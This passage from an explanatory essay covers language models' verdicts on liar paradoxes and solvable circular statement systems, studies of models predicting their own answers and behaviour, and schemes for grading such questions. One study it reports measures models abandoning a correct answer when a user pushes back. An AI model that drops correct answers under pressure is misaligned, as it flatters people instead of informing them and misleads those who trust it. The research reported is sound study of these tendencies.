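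Several of Bae's predictions failed. Later layers did not revise their states more on circular systems than on grounded twins, and attention did not spread more widely over the text. Bae expected constraint twins to look like grounded twins internally, but on the truth direction they looked like circular systems. A classifier trained on internal measurements from three models to pick out the circular system in each pair worked well on the fourth model when it was Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen, but on Gemma it chose the wrong system in 87% of the pairs.

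### Real liars and stronger models

Models did better on real contradictions. They correctly answered INCONSISTENT 64% of the time on the 36 circular systems with no consistent assignment. Qwen also labelled every liar in the English set INCONSISTENT and every truth-teller UNDERDETERMINED. But models also answered INCONSISTENT 43% of the time on the 108 solvable circular systems. Since there were three times as many solvable systems, about two thirds of all the INCONSISTENT verdicts on circular systems were wrong.

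Calling a solvable system contradictory is a different mistake from answering "yes" or "no" to a real liar question. Someone who answers a liar question has missed that it has no consistent answer, and how to score that reply depends on one's theory of truth. In the example above, D has a definite truth value in two-valued logic, so the model's verdict of "inconsistent" is clearly wrong, and a reader who trusts it misses the correct answer.

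The four models are open, and none specializes in reasoning. Qwen was the most accurate and had one of the two smallest effects, so stronger models may make this mistake less often, but four models are too few to show a trend. No published test appears to score frontier models as right or wrong on both liar questions and solvable circular ones. The nearest is *Is the Ladder Measurable* (2026), in which six frontier model families rated 110 statements separately for how true and how false they were. Ratings that suggested a statement was both were most common for ethical conflicts, but the study could not reliably separate these from logical paradoxes. It had no correct answers to compare the ratings with.

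Models can overuse one non-standard verdict on circular statements and underuse another, "neither true nor false", on ordinary ones. If some patients improved on a drug and others did not, "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" both seem neither true nor false. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested seven models on such pairs, and in 95% of scenarios they failed to label both sentences "neither". Four of the seven most often called both false.

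### Models predicting their own answers

Output-based questions require an oracle to predict its own answers. Nobody could correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", but a question about the answer to some other prompt has a right answer, and models often get it wrong. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) had models predict in one session what they would do in another. The best model was 63% accurate at predicting which words it would associate with a given word, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 32% accurate at predicting whether it would answer a request.

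Researchers disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, a particular word among the first ten of their own reply. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. Across four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier dispute over similar findings, in which critics argued that a model is best at predicting models similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself.

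Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own broader behaviour. They measured how often 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models were given the exact test questions, their predictions of their own rates correlated with the measured rates at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies.

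Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. A model can predict its next few words by doing much of the same computation that would produce them, but to predict how often it gives in to pressure, it has to summarize its behavior across many conversations. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review this evidence in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and credit current models with only "quasi-introspection".

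When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict themselves, using records of the models' own behaviour, some predictions improved. But the behaviour changed too, so the trained models partly described how they had behaved before training. As with a published forecast, an accurate self-prediction has to be a fixed point, meaning that it remains correct after training has changed the model.

### Labelling such questions

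A grader, whether human or model, has to choose a labelling scheme before labelling statements. In the example with four statements, D is "true" under Bae's scheme, in Kripke's largest intrinsic fixed point and in revision theory, but "undefined" in Kripke's least fixed point. D is not paradoxical under any of these schemes. An oracle that doesn't know which scheme applies could lose a point for either answer.

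The choice of questions matters as much as the labels. If a test set contains only real paradoxes, a model can get full marks by answering "inconsistent" whenever a statement's truth depends on its own truth or another statement's. That rule would be right on only a quarter of Bae's circular systems. An oracle trained on such a test set might answer "undefined" to the auditor's question about wrong answers, even in the week when nine of the twelve answers were right and the correct reply was "no". Bae recommends that test sets also include solvable circular systems and their grounded twins.

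A model's own verdict is a poor substitute for a label computed by a program. When Bae reran 64 prompts per model one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of 256 labels stayed the same, though the overall gap between circular systems and grounded twins remained. For a short list of statements, a grader can write down the conditions and leave the exhaustive search to a program. The program is needed because models given only the rewritten conditions did worse. On systems with no solution, they correctly answered INCONSISTENT 16% of the time, compared with 64% when given the original wording.

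Automatic checking also works for training. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 puzzle generators with programs that check the answers. One generator produces lists of statements about how many statements in the list are true. The task is to count the consistent ways to label the statements true or false, so no one has to judge which statements are paradoxical.

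Someone still has to translate English questions for the solver, and the translation can depend on facts such as the tally in the auditor's log. A mistake in translation gives the solver the wrong problem, and its answer will look just as certain. Questions about what the oracle will say in reply to another prompt are easier to grade, because the grader can run the oracle on that prompt and compare the two answers.
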